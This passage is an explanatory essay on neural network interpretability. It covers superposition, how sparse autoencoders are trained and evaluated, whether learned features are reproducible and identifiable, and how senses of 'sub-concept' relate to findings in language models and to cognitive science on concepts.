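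Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 airplane components would make little difference either, but this is a guess. If the 37 components have similar functions, removing one should have a small effect even if the group as a whole is essential. There is strong evidence that no single component holds the concept, but much weaker evidence that no group of them does.

Training a network sometimes seems to produce neurons dedicated to a single property, though apparently only in some layers. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) looked for more than 100 properties in seven language models, using classifiers that could read only a limited number of neurons. In early layers, the models represented many properties with small combinations of neurons. In middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to higher-level properties of the context.

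### Three properties in two neurons

Superposition explains why a network might use directions that don't line up with its neurons. A layer with two neurons has only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three properties if their directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the properties' directions is −0.5. A later layer reads each property by taking a dot product with its direction and setting negative results to zero.

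| Active properties | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at strength 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A at 1, B at 0.5 | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C at 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one property is active, the readings are perfect. When two are equally active, each appears at half its true strength, and if one is weaker, it can disappear. When all three are equally active, they cancel out, and the layer is in the same state as if it had received no input. Neither neuron stands for one property, because the first rises with A and falls with B and C, while the second rises with B and falls with C.

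This arrangement is useful if the properties rarely occur together. Most properties are absent from most images, so a network can represent more of them with only occasional errors. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store more properties than they had neurons, and found that the directions spread out into regular shapes, including triangles like this one. Layers in real networks have room for many more directions that barely overlap. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 typically has a magnitude of only about 0.02.

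### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

If a layer stores its properties in superposition, researchers have to find the directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions.

1. Researchers run the original network on a large number of inputs and record the activation list at one layer each time. The original network does not change.
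2. They give the autoencoder random starting values for two sets of weights. One set, the encoder, will decide which dictionary items to use. The other set is the dictionary itself.
3. For each recorded list, the encoder calculates a strength for every item, much like a dot product, and a rule then sets most of the strengths to zero.
4. The autoencoder multiplies each remaining item by its strength and adds the results to rebuild the list.
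5. A loss score measures how badly it did. In the standard version, given by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the loss is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt lists, plus a penalty that keeps the number of active items low.
6. The training program changes both sets of weights slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats the process with more lists until the improvement stops.
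7. Researchers look at the inputs that activate each item and try to say what they have in common.

The penalty makes the dictionary learn patterns that often recur. Suppose the activation list is (3, 0, 4) and the penalty is 0.1 times the total strength. A dictionary that contained only single neurons would rebuild the list exactly with strength 3 on the first and 4 on the third, for a loss of 0.7. A dictionary with the item (0.6, 0, 0.8) could rebuild it with that item alone at strength 5, for a loss of 0.5. If lists like this are common, training will push an item towards that direction. Items need a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making them longer and their strengths smaller. The penalty also makes the learned strengths slightly too low. At strength 4.95, the rebuilt list is slightly wrong, but the loss falls to just under 0.498.

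Barez and colleagues trace the idea to sparse coding research in the 1990s, before it was used on networks. In that research, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a similar model on natural images and got items that resembled the edge-detecting receptive fields of simple cells. The idea is also a partial return to Barlow's doctrine, because only a few of very many items are active at once, although each item is now a direction instead of a cell.

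In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers discusses a dictionary of 34 million items that Anthropic trained on its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. About 100 items were active at a time, and just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have an item of their own. Anthropic described the items as concepts represented inside the model. Chalmers prefers the more neutral word "feature", because an item that people can interpret may not be a representation.

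This caution is justified because training rewards short and accurate descriptions of the original network's activations. The loss doesn't measure what those descriptions mean or how the network uses its activations. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an experiment by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders were trained on language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The autoencoders still produced items with plausible interpretations.

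### Representational atoms

In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose a definition of the basic units of a network's representations, which they call *atoms*. A set of directions counts as a layer's atoms if every activation list is a weighted sum of at most K of the directions, and no two directions overlap by more than a small amount.

The ordinary dot product is a questionable measure of overlap because it depends on how the network scales its neurons. Doubling a neuron's activity and halving the weights that read it doesn't change the network's behavior. But it turns the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which overlap by 0.6. Hu and colleagues therefore use a corrected dot product, which they calculate from the dictionary. If a dictionary had exactly as many independent items as the layer has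 dimensions, this correction would put them all at right angles.

How much overlap is acceptable depends on how many atoms are active at once. If K are active, the overlap between any two must stay below

1 / (2K − 1)

The limit is 1/5 (0.2) for K = 3 and 1/99 (about 0.01) for K = 50. Below the limit, each activation list has only one description using K or fewer atoms.

To see why, suppose a list had two different descriptions. Subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2K atoms that adds up to zero. The strongest atom in that combination, with strength *s*, would have to be cancelled by the other atoms, of which there are at most 2K − 1. Each can cancel at most *s* times the overlap. If the overlap is below 1/(2K − 1), together they cancel less than *s*, so the combination can't add up to zero.

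The three directions in the plane overlap by 0.5, which is below the limit of 1 for K = 1 but above the limit of 1/3 for K = 2. Descriptions can be ambiguous for K = 2, because A and B together, both at strength 1, produce the same activations as C at strength −1. But the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a dictionary that breaks it may still give unique descriptions of the lists that actually occur.

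Hu and colleagues then score candidate units in two ways. *Fidelity* measures how much of the variation in the activations the units reproduce. *Stability* measures how nearly the units meet the overlap condition. It is the largest share of cases for which the condition holds, after setting aside the most overlapping pairs and the inputs with the most active units. The ideal score for both is 100. Stability here does not measure whether a unit keeps its content across contexts or whether a second training run would find it again.

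Neurons scored low on stability but high on fidelity, as expected, because the activations are sums of what the neurons contribute. *Gemma Scope*, a published collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, generally had higher stability but lower fidelity than neurons. Hu and colleagues also trained their own autoencoders, which differed in the rule that sets strengths to zero. ReLU removes negative strengths, TopK keeps a fixed number of the highest, and JumpReLU removes any below a threshold that it learns for each item. The new method, BiJumpReLU, adds a second threshold for negative strengths, so an item can also be active in reverse. The table gives the average scores for six layers of the smaller Gemma model, Gemma2-2B, on text from Wikipedia.

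| Dictionary | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, larger version | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| ReLU | 75.5 | 85.6 |
| TopK, 50 active | 88.7 | 39.3 |
| TopK, 20 active | 79.6 | 84.9 |
| JumpReLU | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3 | 99.8 |

BiJumpReLU had the best average stability and fidelity in all eight combinations of model and data. The models included two image generators. Its stability was always above 98, and its fidelity was above 95 in seven combinations and 85.5 in the other.

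A threshold can separate active items from cross-talk. Suppose three items are active at strength 1 and no two items overlap by more than 0.1. The reading for an inactive item is then at most 0.3, and the reading for an active one is between 0.8 and 1.2, so any threshold between 0.3 and 0.8 identifies the right three. The readings for the active items may still be wrong by up to 0.2. Hu and colleagues claim exact reconstruction in their theorem, but they prove only that the method recovers which items are active and with which sign.

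The stability score depends heavily on how many items are active. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size of the Gemma2-2B layers, have an ordinary overlap below 1/99 about 37 per cent of the time. A dictionary of random directions with 50 active would therefore score about 37, close to TopK's 39.3. Reducing the number of active items to 20 more than doubled the TopK score but lowered fidelity. BiJumpReLU combines high stability with high fidelity. However, a dictionary of about 221,000 items has more than 24 billion pairs, so a score of 99.8 still leaves roughly 50 million that may overlap too much.

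The comparison with Gemma Scope also gives the new method an advantage, because Google trained those dictionaries on general text, while Hu and colleagues trained theirs on the kind of data used in the test. They had 300,000 activation lists per layer, fewer than 1.5 per dictionary item. With so few lists, a dictionary can do well partly by fitting those particular lists, so high fidelity on new ones would be more convincing.

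Hu and colleagues also asked whether stable units tend to have one meaning. For each autoencoder and layer, they picked ten units at random and up to ten inputs that activated each. A language model, with human checks, judged what share of the inputs fitted a single pattern. For images, people alone made this judgment. Across 40 combinations of data, model and type of autoencoder, stability and this share had a rank correlation of 0.71. The correlation was positive for every model, ranging from 0.37 to 0.93.

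The correlation is across autoencoders, so it doesn't show that the more distinct atoms within one dictionary have clearer meanings. An autoencoder that activates fewer atoms per input gets a higher stability score by definition, and each of its atoms may also respond to a narrower range of inputs, which could explain the correlation on its own. Having one meaning also doesn't make an atom a human concept, since very few atoms matched a single element in an expert-made catalogue of meanings.

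### Do different training runs find the same units?

Low overlap guarantees that a given dictionary describes each list in only one way, but not that another training run would find the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For dictionaries of 131,000 items on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent of the items appeared in both runs. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

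Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement in a smaller case. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 items, on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model. They counted two items as the same if their overlap was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. This standard is loose, but chance matches at that level are very unlikely in a space with hundreds of dimensions. On average, an item reappeared in another run about 75 per cent of the time. Many items came back in nearly every run, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between.

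Removing the reliable items, those that reappeared, damaged both the rebuilt activations and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unreliable ones. That ratio was chosen because unreliable items are active less often. Unreliable items also tended to respond to superficial properties of the text. The word "substring" occurred in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for reliable items.

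The individual directions of the unreliable items changed from run to run, but as a group the items occupied much the same region of the activation space, so they were not just noise. The loop of curve orientations that Fel and colleagues found in InceptionV1 is a similar case. In both, a region of several dimensions is reproducible rather than a single direction.

### When is a dictionary unique?

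More data won't always settle which units are the right ones. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give an example. Suppose a measurement is high half the time and low half the time. One possible explanation is that there are two equally common hidden concepts, W, which always produces a high reading, and X, which always produces a low one. Another is that a concept Y is present three quarters of the time and produces a high reading in two thirds of those cases, while a concept Z is present the rest of the time and always produces a low one. Both explanations predict the same measurements, but after a low reading, the first implies that X is present, while the second leaves Y and Z equally likely. Choosing between them requires assumptions about how concepts produce activations, which differ between autoencoders.

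Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders using the same dictionary can reconstruct the activations equally well but choose different items for the same input. A researcher might then find the same item for "dog" in two runs, yet get different answers about which pictures activate it. They also show that the dictionary and the choice of items become nearly unique if the reconstruction is accurate, the data are plentiful, and the items are distinct enough and occur in varied combinations. The distinctness condition covers only combinations that occur in the data, so it is easier to meet than one covering every possible combination, but the guarantee applies only to data of that kind.

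Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a stronger result from stronger assumptions. They assume that a true dictionary exists, that each activation list is an exact sum of at most K of its items, and that the inputs cover every combination of K items at varied strengths. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary with sufficiently distinct items can describe the same lists using fewer items per input. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many items for some inputs. The theorem doesn't show that real networks have such a dictionary. The reproducible regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found suggest that some of what networks store may not divide into single directions.

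The theorem's requirement of varied combinations links uniqueness to recombination. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes "sidewalktree" plus a word for "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are then more efficient. If the two always occurred together, there would be no reason in the data to prefer separate words. Likewise, an autoencoder can separate two properties only if its training data contain one without the other, however separable they are in the world.

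Peng and colleagues also derive the prediction that dictionaries too small to hold every item should contain the most common ones first, and that larger dictionaries should keep them. They tested this on two models that turn a piece of text into a single list of numbers. About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 items had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 items, and common items were more likely to persist than rare ones. When they trained dictionaries on different collections of text, between 26 and 59 per cent of the directions matched. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the median was 1 per cent and the maximum 15 per cent.

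This helps to reconcile the earlier results. Gerasimov and colleagues' reliable items were active at 0.44 per cent of positions in the text, compared with 0.18 per cent for the unreliable ones. The large dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose trained probably contained many rare items, which would lower the agreement between runs. Single directions are therefore plausible units for common properties. A researcher who finds a clear-looking item for a rare property in one dictionary should check whether it appears in others before treating it as part of the network.

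Some of the disagreement between runs also comes from the encoder, which selects the active items in one quick calculation. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces this step with a separate search for the best few items for each input. The method almost perfectly recovered a known dictionary from artificial data, and it made separate runs agree much more closely on real vision and language models. This agreement does not show whether the network uses the items.

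## Is a sub-concept a kind, a part or a smaller ingredient?

People use "sub-concept" for at least four different things. A sub-concept of ZEBRA could be the stripe detector that helps a network recognise zebras, the concept of a zebra's leg, or the concept of a mountain zebra. It could also be a finer ingredient of the representation, one that no word describes. Whether sub-concepts are the real units of thought depends on which of these the term refers to.

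### Stages, parts and kinds

*Stages of processing* depend on which representations a system computes from which others. A network that recognises zebras might detect edges first, then stripes, then the animal. Another network might skip the stripes and rely on the animal's outline.

*Wholes and parts* are things in the world, not in the network. Stripes are parts of the coat, and the coat and legs are parts of the zebra. A zebra in tall grass still has legs even if no leg detector responds to them.

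*General and specific kinds* classify a thing by what it is. A zebra is a member of the horse family, and every member of the horse family is an animal, so anything true of all animals is true of zebras. Parts don't work this way. A zebra's leg is not a zebra, and facts about the zebra may not be true of the leg, which can weigh ten kilograms when the zebra weighs three hundred.

ZEBRA comes late in processing, after edges and stripes, but it is a fairly specific kind, well below ANIMAL. A "higher-level" concept can therefore mean either a later one or a more general one. Networks detect edges before objects, but this doesn't show whether they recognise something as an animal before they recognise it as a zebra.

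Kinds don't always fit into a single tree. Priyanka Mehta's textbook *Memory & Cognition* gives the example of food, which includes some plants and some animals but not all of either. In 1969, Collins and Quillian found some evidence for a mental tree. People were faster to confirm that a canary is a bird than that it is an animal, as if they had to move up the tree one level at a time. But a web of associations would also explain this if people link canaries more strongly with birds than with animals, and a web can link food to both plants and animals.

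### The level people name first

In 1976 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people usually name things at a middle level of generality, which the researchers called the *basic level*. People who see a picture of a kitchen chair say "chair", not "furniture" or "kitchen chair". When asked, people listed few attributes for furniture, many for chairs, and only slightly more for kitchen chairs. The basic level therefore gives a lot of information while making only a fairly coarse distinction.

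The basic level is hard to predict from biology. Rosch expected it to include MAPLE and TROUT, but her participants treated TREE and FISH as basic. The basic level also varies with the situation. Mehta points out that "cat" is a useless answer when someone at a cat shelter asks "what's that one?"

"Basic" here means easiest to use, which is different from having no smaller components. People may say "zebra" first even if their representation of a zebra consists of many finer ones.

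### Ingredients too fine to name

In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that neural networks are best understood at a *subconceptual level*, between individual nerve cells and the concepts people consciously use. On his account, a pattern of activity across many network elements represents ZEBRA, and each element's activity is an ingredient of that pattern. One ingredient might track a mixture of contrast, posture and background that has no name in English. Rules that use concepts, such as "zebras are animals", would then describe the network only approximately. Smolensky compared this to how Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

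An ingredient is different from a narrower kind. Mountain zebras are a narrower kind because they are all zebras, but only some zebras are mountain zebras. An ingredient, such as a representation of stripes, could be present for every zebra and also for tabby cats and deckchairs.

| Sense of "sub-concept" | Example for ZEBRA | Relation to ZEBRA |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier stage | Stripe detector | The network computes ZEBRA from it |
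| Part | LEG | A zebra has one |
| Narrower kind | MOUNTAIN ZEBRA | Every example is a zebra |
| Finer ingredient | An unnamed component of the activity | It helps to make up the pattern for ZEBRA |

A network can detect parts first and use them to detect the whole, as in the circuit where a car detector draws on window and wheel detectors. Most of the newer research concerns kinds and ingredients, usually in language models.

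### Kinds as perpendicular directions

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, asked how a language model should represent a general kind and a more specific one. They studied the final layer, where the dot product of the model's activations with each word's vector determines how likely that word is to come next. They required that adding a vector for "animal" to the activations should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between one animal and another. They proved that, if such vectors exist, the vector for a general kind must be perpendicular to the difference between that vector and the vector for the more specific kind.

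For example, suppose the vectors are:

animal = (2, 0, 0)
horse family = (2, 2, 0)
zebra = (2, 2, 1)
donkey = (2, 2, −1)

The vectors for zebra and animal have a dot product of 4 and a cosine of 0.67, so they are not perpendicular. But the horse family minus animal is (0, 2, 0), which is perpendicular to animal, and zebra minus the horse family is (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to the horse family. Adding the animal vector to the model's activations raises the scores of zebra and donkey by 4 each, so the odds between them stay the same. Adding (0, 0, 1) raises the odds of zebra over donkey without changing how strongly the activations point towards animal.

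In this scheme, the representation of a zebra is the representation of an animal plus two refinements. Each concept is therefore a sub-concept of the other in a different sense, since ZEBRA is a narrower kind than ANIMAL and ANIMAL is an ingredient of ZEBRA.

Park and colleagues tested the idea on WordNet, a database that arranges English word meanings from general to specific. They estimated vectors for 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories in the language model Gemma-2B, using 70 per cent of each category's words. The remaining words matched their category's vector about as closely as predicted, and random words had almost no match. Adding the direction from plant to animal multiplied the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170 on average. It hardly changed the average odds of a reptile word over a mammal word, but the odds for a typical pair of these words rose or fell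 by a factor of about three.

The predicted right angles also appeared, but they are harder to interpret. They remained when Park and colleagues shuffled the word vectors. A category's words also belong to the more general category above it, and this overlap is enough to produce right angles. Park and colleagues removed the overlap by estimating each category from its own random sample of words. The right angles then disappeared from the shuffled vectors but remained in the real ones.

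*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the same geometry appears practically everywhere, including places where it shouldn't. The objection applies to both the right angles and another of Park and colleagues' findings, that sibling categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a simple shape. The shape is weak evidence on its own, because almost any three points form a triangle.

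Even if the right angles reflect meaning, they may not reflect a mechanism for handling kinds. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, noted that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text, and found that this tendency falls by about 70 per cent with each step through the hierarchy. Vectors they built from this pattern alone had nearly the same right angles as Gemma's. Their theory also predicts that the directions of greatest variation separate broad kinds first, such as plants from animals, and then narrower ones, such as birds from fish. They confirmed this in Gemma and in word2vec, a much simpler model based on which words occur together.

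This explanation makes the geometry less informative about how a model reasons. "Zebra" also occurs near "stripes" and "savannah", which are not broader categories that include zebras. The vectors may reflect which words occur together without showing whether the model infers that something is an animal because it is a zebra.

The method of Park and colleagues also covers only the final layer and words that the model treats as a single piece. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, extended the search to earlier layers and to longer names, such as Babe Ruth as a baseball player. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports similar angles averaged across layers. The cosine between general and specific kinds was about 0.72, and the difference between them was again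 nearly perpendicular to the general kind. The differences for sibling kinds pointed partly away from each other (cosine about −0.30). Some of that may be arithmetic, because if a general kind's vector is roughly the average of its specific kinds' vectors, the differences have to cancel out and can't all point the same way.

### Items that split and items with holes

Sparse autoencoders don't start from a list of kinds, but the items they learn depend on the size of the dictionary. One item for mathematics in a small dictionary may become separate items for algebra and geometry in a larger one. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a similar split in a Gemma Scope dictionary, which had separate items for words beginning with lowercase "l" and capital "L". They consider such splits fairly harmless because both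 items are still easy to identify.

They also found a more troublesome effect, which they call *absorption*. One item in a Gemma dictionary seemed to respond to words beginning with S, but it did not activate on "short". An item for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction was only slightly aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active as the general item would normally be, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the first letter. Switching off the "short" item greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter, but not when the researchers first removed the part of the item that pointed along the "starts with S" direction.

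This happens because of the penalty on total strength. Suppose a word for an ordinary animal produces the activations (1, 0), and "zebra" produces (1, 1), where the second number represents what is special about zebras. If the penalty is 0.1 times the total strength, representing "zebra" with a separate item for each number gives a penalty of 0.2. A single item pointing along (1, 1) needs a strength of 1.41, which gives a penalty of only 0.14. The dictionary with the lowest penalty therefore has an "animal" item that is active for every animal except zebras.

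Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data containing four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only with another, as a specific kind occurs only with its general kind, the item for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Changing the dictionary's size or the number of active items did not eliminate it.

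The gap is in the dictionary rather than the network, since an ordinary linear decoder could detect from the network's activations that "short" begins with S. Someone who relied on the dictionary would wrongly conclude that the network has a concept of S-words that excludes "short".

### Taking Einstein apart

If larger dictionaries have narrower items, a large enough dictionary might reach the smallest units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any dictionary is unique, complete and *atomic*, meaning that its items can't be broken down further.

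They first moved items from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If adding an item improved the reconstruction of the network's activations, the smaller dictionary had been missing something. On GPT-2, 657 of the items in a 1,536-item dictionary had no close match in a 768-item one, including an item that responded to the phrase "make sure". So the smaller dictionary was incomplete, not just coarser than the larger one.

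They then trained a second autoencoder on a dictionary of 49,152 items, treating each item's direction as if it were an activation list. The new dictionary had only 2,304 items and used about four of them to describe each original item. It broke an item for Albert Einstein into items for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When a language model was given only the descriptions of an item's components, it picked the right item from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

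These components don't follow any one of the orderings. "Scientist" and "famous person" are general kinds that Einstein belongs to. People associate Germany and electricity with him, and the capital E is part of how his name is spelled. None of these is a part of Einstein or a narrower kind of him.

Larger dictionaries can also contain items that are *less* basic. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six items could have one for each colour and each shape, and would use two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary of nine could have one for each combination and would use only one, so the penalty favours it. As the dictionary grows, "blue" appears to split into "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", but each new item combines two simpler ones. A narrower kind is often a combination of more general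 properties, so it isn't necessarily more basic.

Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size gives a complete set of smallest units, and they weren't sure that such a set exists. Their second dictionary accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the first one's items, so it may have missed much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The experiment shows that many items share components, but it doesn't show that those components fully describe each item.

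### Finding narrower kinds on purpose

*Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) describes a method called *Concept Splitting*. It starts with an image network trained to predict labelled concepts, such as "contains vegetables", before it gives its final answer. For each concept, the network produces a list of numbers that can hold more detail than the label. The method trains one sparse autoencoder on the lists from pictures where the network predicts vegetables, and another on the lists from pictures where it doesn't. The first autoencoder can find features for onions and carrots, even though nobody labelled either.

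Hill and colleagues then train a new network with both levels of concept. A person can correct its mistakes at either level, for instance by telling it that a picture does contain onions, and the network updates its answer. They tested the method on several datasets, including computer-generated pictures of kitchens whose exact contents they knew. In a user study, people could understand the sub-concepts the method found. A coarse concept's representation can therefore contain information about narrower kinds that were not labelled.

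However, the method doesn't check that a sub-concept is a kind. Hill and colleagues define a sub-concept of "contains vegetables" as something that is active only when vegetables are present, or only when they are absent. A visible leg could meet the first condition for "contains a zebra" if every leg in the pictures belonged to a zebra. The procedure also guarantees that the definition is met, because it marks a sub-concept found among the vegetable pictures as absent from all the others. If it found a sub-concept for chopping boards among the vegetable pictures, it would label a picture of a chopping board with only bread on it as lacking that sub-concept.

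The new network also bases its estimate of how likely a general concept is partly on its most likely sub-concept. This works if the list of sub-concepts is complete. If the method found onions and carrots but not leeks, the network would have less evidence for predicting vegetables from a picture of leeks. People, by contrast, can apply the concept of a vegetable to one they have never seen before.

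### Comparing learned units with the finest human meanings

The most direct comparison between learned units and human concepts uses HowNet, a dictionary in which experts describe word meanings with a fixed set of *sememes*, the most fine-grained meanings they recognise. Hu and colleagues used it to test the units, or atoms, that their autoencoders found in three language models. If human concepts were the models' basic units, many sememes should each match a single atom.

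They treated each sememe as the set of HowNet entries that have it. DISTRICT, for example, covers 1,076 entries, and MALAWI covers eight. They kept the 2,135 of HowNet's 2,540 sememes that covered at least two entries. They then ran about 123,000 entries through each model, trained an autoencoder at every layer, and treated each atom as the set of entries that activated it. This let them compare sememes and atoms with two standard measures:

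precision = share of the atom's entries that belong to the sememe
recall = share of the sememe's entries that activate the atom

The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), is high only if both precision and recall are high. For each sememe, Hu and colleagues searched all the layers for the atom with the best F1 score. They then built a combination by repeatedly adding whichever atom improved the score most, until no addition improved it or the combination reached a maximum size. The table gives the averages.

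| | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single atom: precision | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Best single atom: recall | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Best single atom: F1 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Combination: precision | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Combination: recall | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Combination: F1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Atoms in the combination | 62 | 54 | 58 |

Only about 1 per cent of sememes matched a single atom, and most needed more than six. Sememes that covered more entries tended to need more atoms. MALAWI needed two atoms in each of the Gemma models, and the only extra entry they matched was "Kwacha", the country's currency. DISTRICT needed 49 in the smaller Gemma model, and together they matched nearly all the right entries, but also "hardtack", "protease" and "couple with big age gap".

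Hu and colleagues conclude that atoms are finer components that combine to form human concepts. Their results count against a simple match between human concepts and the learned units, but the atoms look more like narrower kinds than like Smolensky's ingredients. An ingredient of DISTRICT should be active for most districts, and perhaps for many other things, which would give it high recall and low precision. The best atoms had high precision and low recall. Adding more atoms raised recall and left precision almost unchanged, as one would expect if each atom covered a different group of districts.

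The search itself favours this result. An ingredient that was active for every district, but also for nine times as many other entries, would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.1 and an F1 score of 0.18. An atom for a small group of districts, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.23, would rank higher, with an F1 score of 0.35. Widely shared ingredients might therefore exist in these models without appearing among the best matches.

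The number of atoms needed to match a sememe also depends on the size of the dictionary. Each layer's dictionary had between 143,000 and 147,000 atoms, more than the number of entries. If each entry activated ten atoms, the average atom would respond to only about eight entries, and most would be too narrow to cover a sememe as broad as DISTRICT. A smaller dictionary would probably have broader atoms, so fewer would be needed. Hu and colleagues tested whether combinations scored better when they drew on a wider range of layers, and found that they didn't. Trying to match random sets of entries would be a stronger test, because a search through millions of atoms can find good combinations by chance.

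Park and colleagues found a single vector for each of hundreds of categories, including broad ones like ANIMAL. This is compatible with the HowNet result, because one vector can be the sum of many dictionary items. A later stage could read that vector with a single dot product, so a concept can be one unit for that stage even if an autoencoder divides the same activity into dozens. The HowNet comparison records only which entries activate which atoms, so we can't tell from it whether the models use DISTRICT as a whole or only the smaller groups within it.

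## Does a unit keep its content when its context changes?

Coffee in a cup is a hot liquid, but coffee in a can is usually a dry powder. If a network represents coffee with a pattern of activity, that pattern may differ between the cup and the can. In *Proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) used this kind of example to argue that the parts of a network's representations change with context in a way that words don't. This bears on the test of stability, which is whether the same vehicle keeps the same content when its surroundings change.

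### Taking away the cup

In a 1984 debate, Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of neural networks as models of thought, suggested that a network's representation of coffee is what remains when we subtract its representation of a cup without coffee from that of a cup with coffee. Smolensky tried this on an imaginary network whose elements stand for properties such as "hot liquid", "burnt odor" and "brown liquid contacting porcelain". The subtraction removes the cup's handle and leaves a hot brown liquid that smells burnt and touches porcelain. The result represents coffee only as we find it in a cup. Starting with the representation of a can, a tree or a man with coffee would leave something different.

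With made-up numbers, the results for a cup and a can might look like this:

| | Burnt smell | Brown | Liquid | Touches porcelain | Powder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup with coffee minus cup without | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Can with coffee minus can without | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The cosine between these two lists is only 0.58, so they are different vehicles. But a later stage that adds the first two numbers and ignores the rest gets 2 in both cases. Smolensky thought that coffee patterns have a "family resemblance" of this sort, and that what they share lets a network treat coffee in similar ways across contexts. The coffee representation therefore fails the stability test if the whole pattern has to stay the same, but passes if later stages only have to extract the same content from it.

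In the table, the property of touching porcelain belongs to neither the coffee nor the cup alone. If a network added a fixed coffee pattern to the pattern for the container, subtracting the container's pattern would leave the same coffee pattern for every container. How much a representation depends on context is therefore partly a matter of how much activity reflects the *combination* of an item and its context, beyond what each contributes separately. We can't learn how large this share is in a brain from an imaginary network, but we can measure it by recording from neurons.

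### Do people's concepts have a stable core?

Psychologists have a similar dispute about what comes to mind when people think of something. Barsalou (1982), in *Context-independent and context-dependent information in concepts*, proposed that concepts contain two types of property. A word always activates its context-independent properties, which form its core meaning, but it activates its context-dependent properties only when the context makes them relevant.

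*Context-independent and Context-Dependent Information in Concepts*, the software company Cedrus' version of an experiment by Barsalou, uses the example of a bear. Context-independent properties, such as being furry or dangerous, may come to mind whenever someone reads "bear". A sentence about a bear with pneumonia might also bring to mind a context-dependent property, having lungs. Barsalou tested this distinction by asking people to read sentences and then confirm that something had a certain property. A relevant sentence helped them confirm context-dependent properties but made little difference to context-independent ones.

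These results fit Machery's definition of a concept, which excludes facts that people recall only when something prompts them. The fact that bears have lungs could be one example.

Barsalou has since moved away from the idea of stable cores. In *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends* (2016), he calls flexible, context-dependent representations a hallmark of conceptual processing. He criticises Bradford Mahon's view that thinking always begins with abstract conceptual knowledge and only sometimes spreads to perceptual and motor systems. As alternatives, he cites work by Casasanto and Lupyan, Yee and Thompson-Schill, and Lebois and colleagues.

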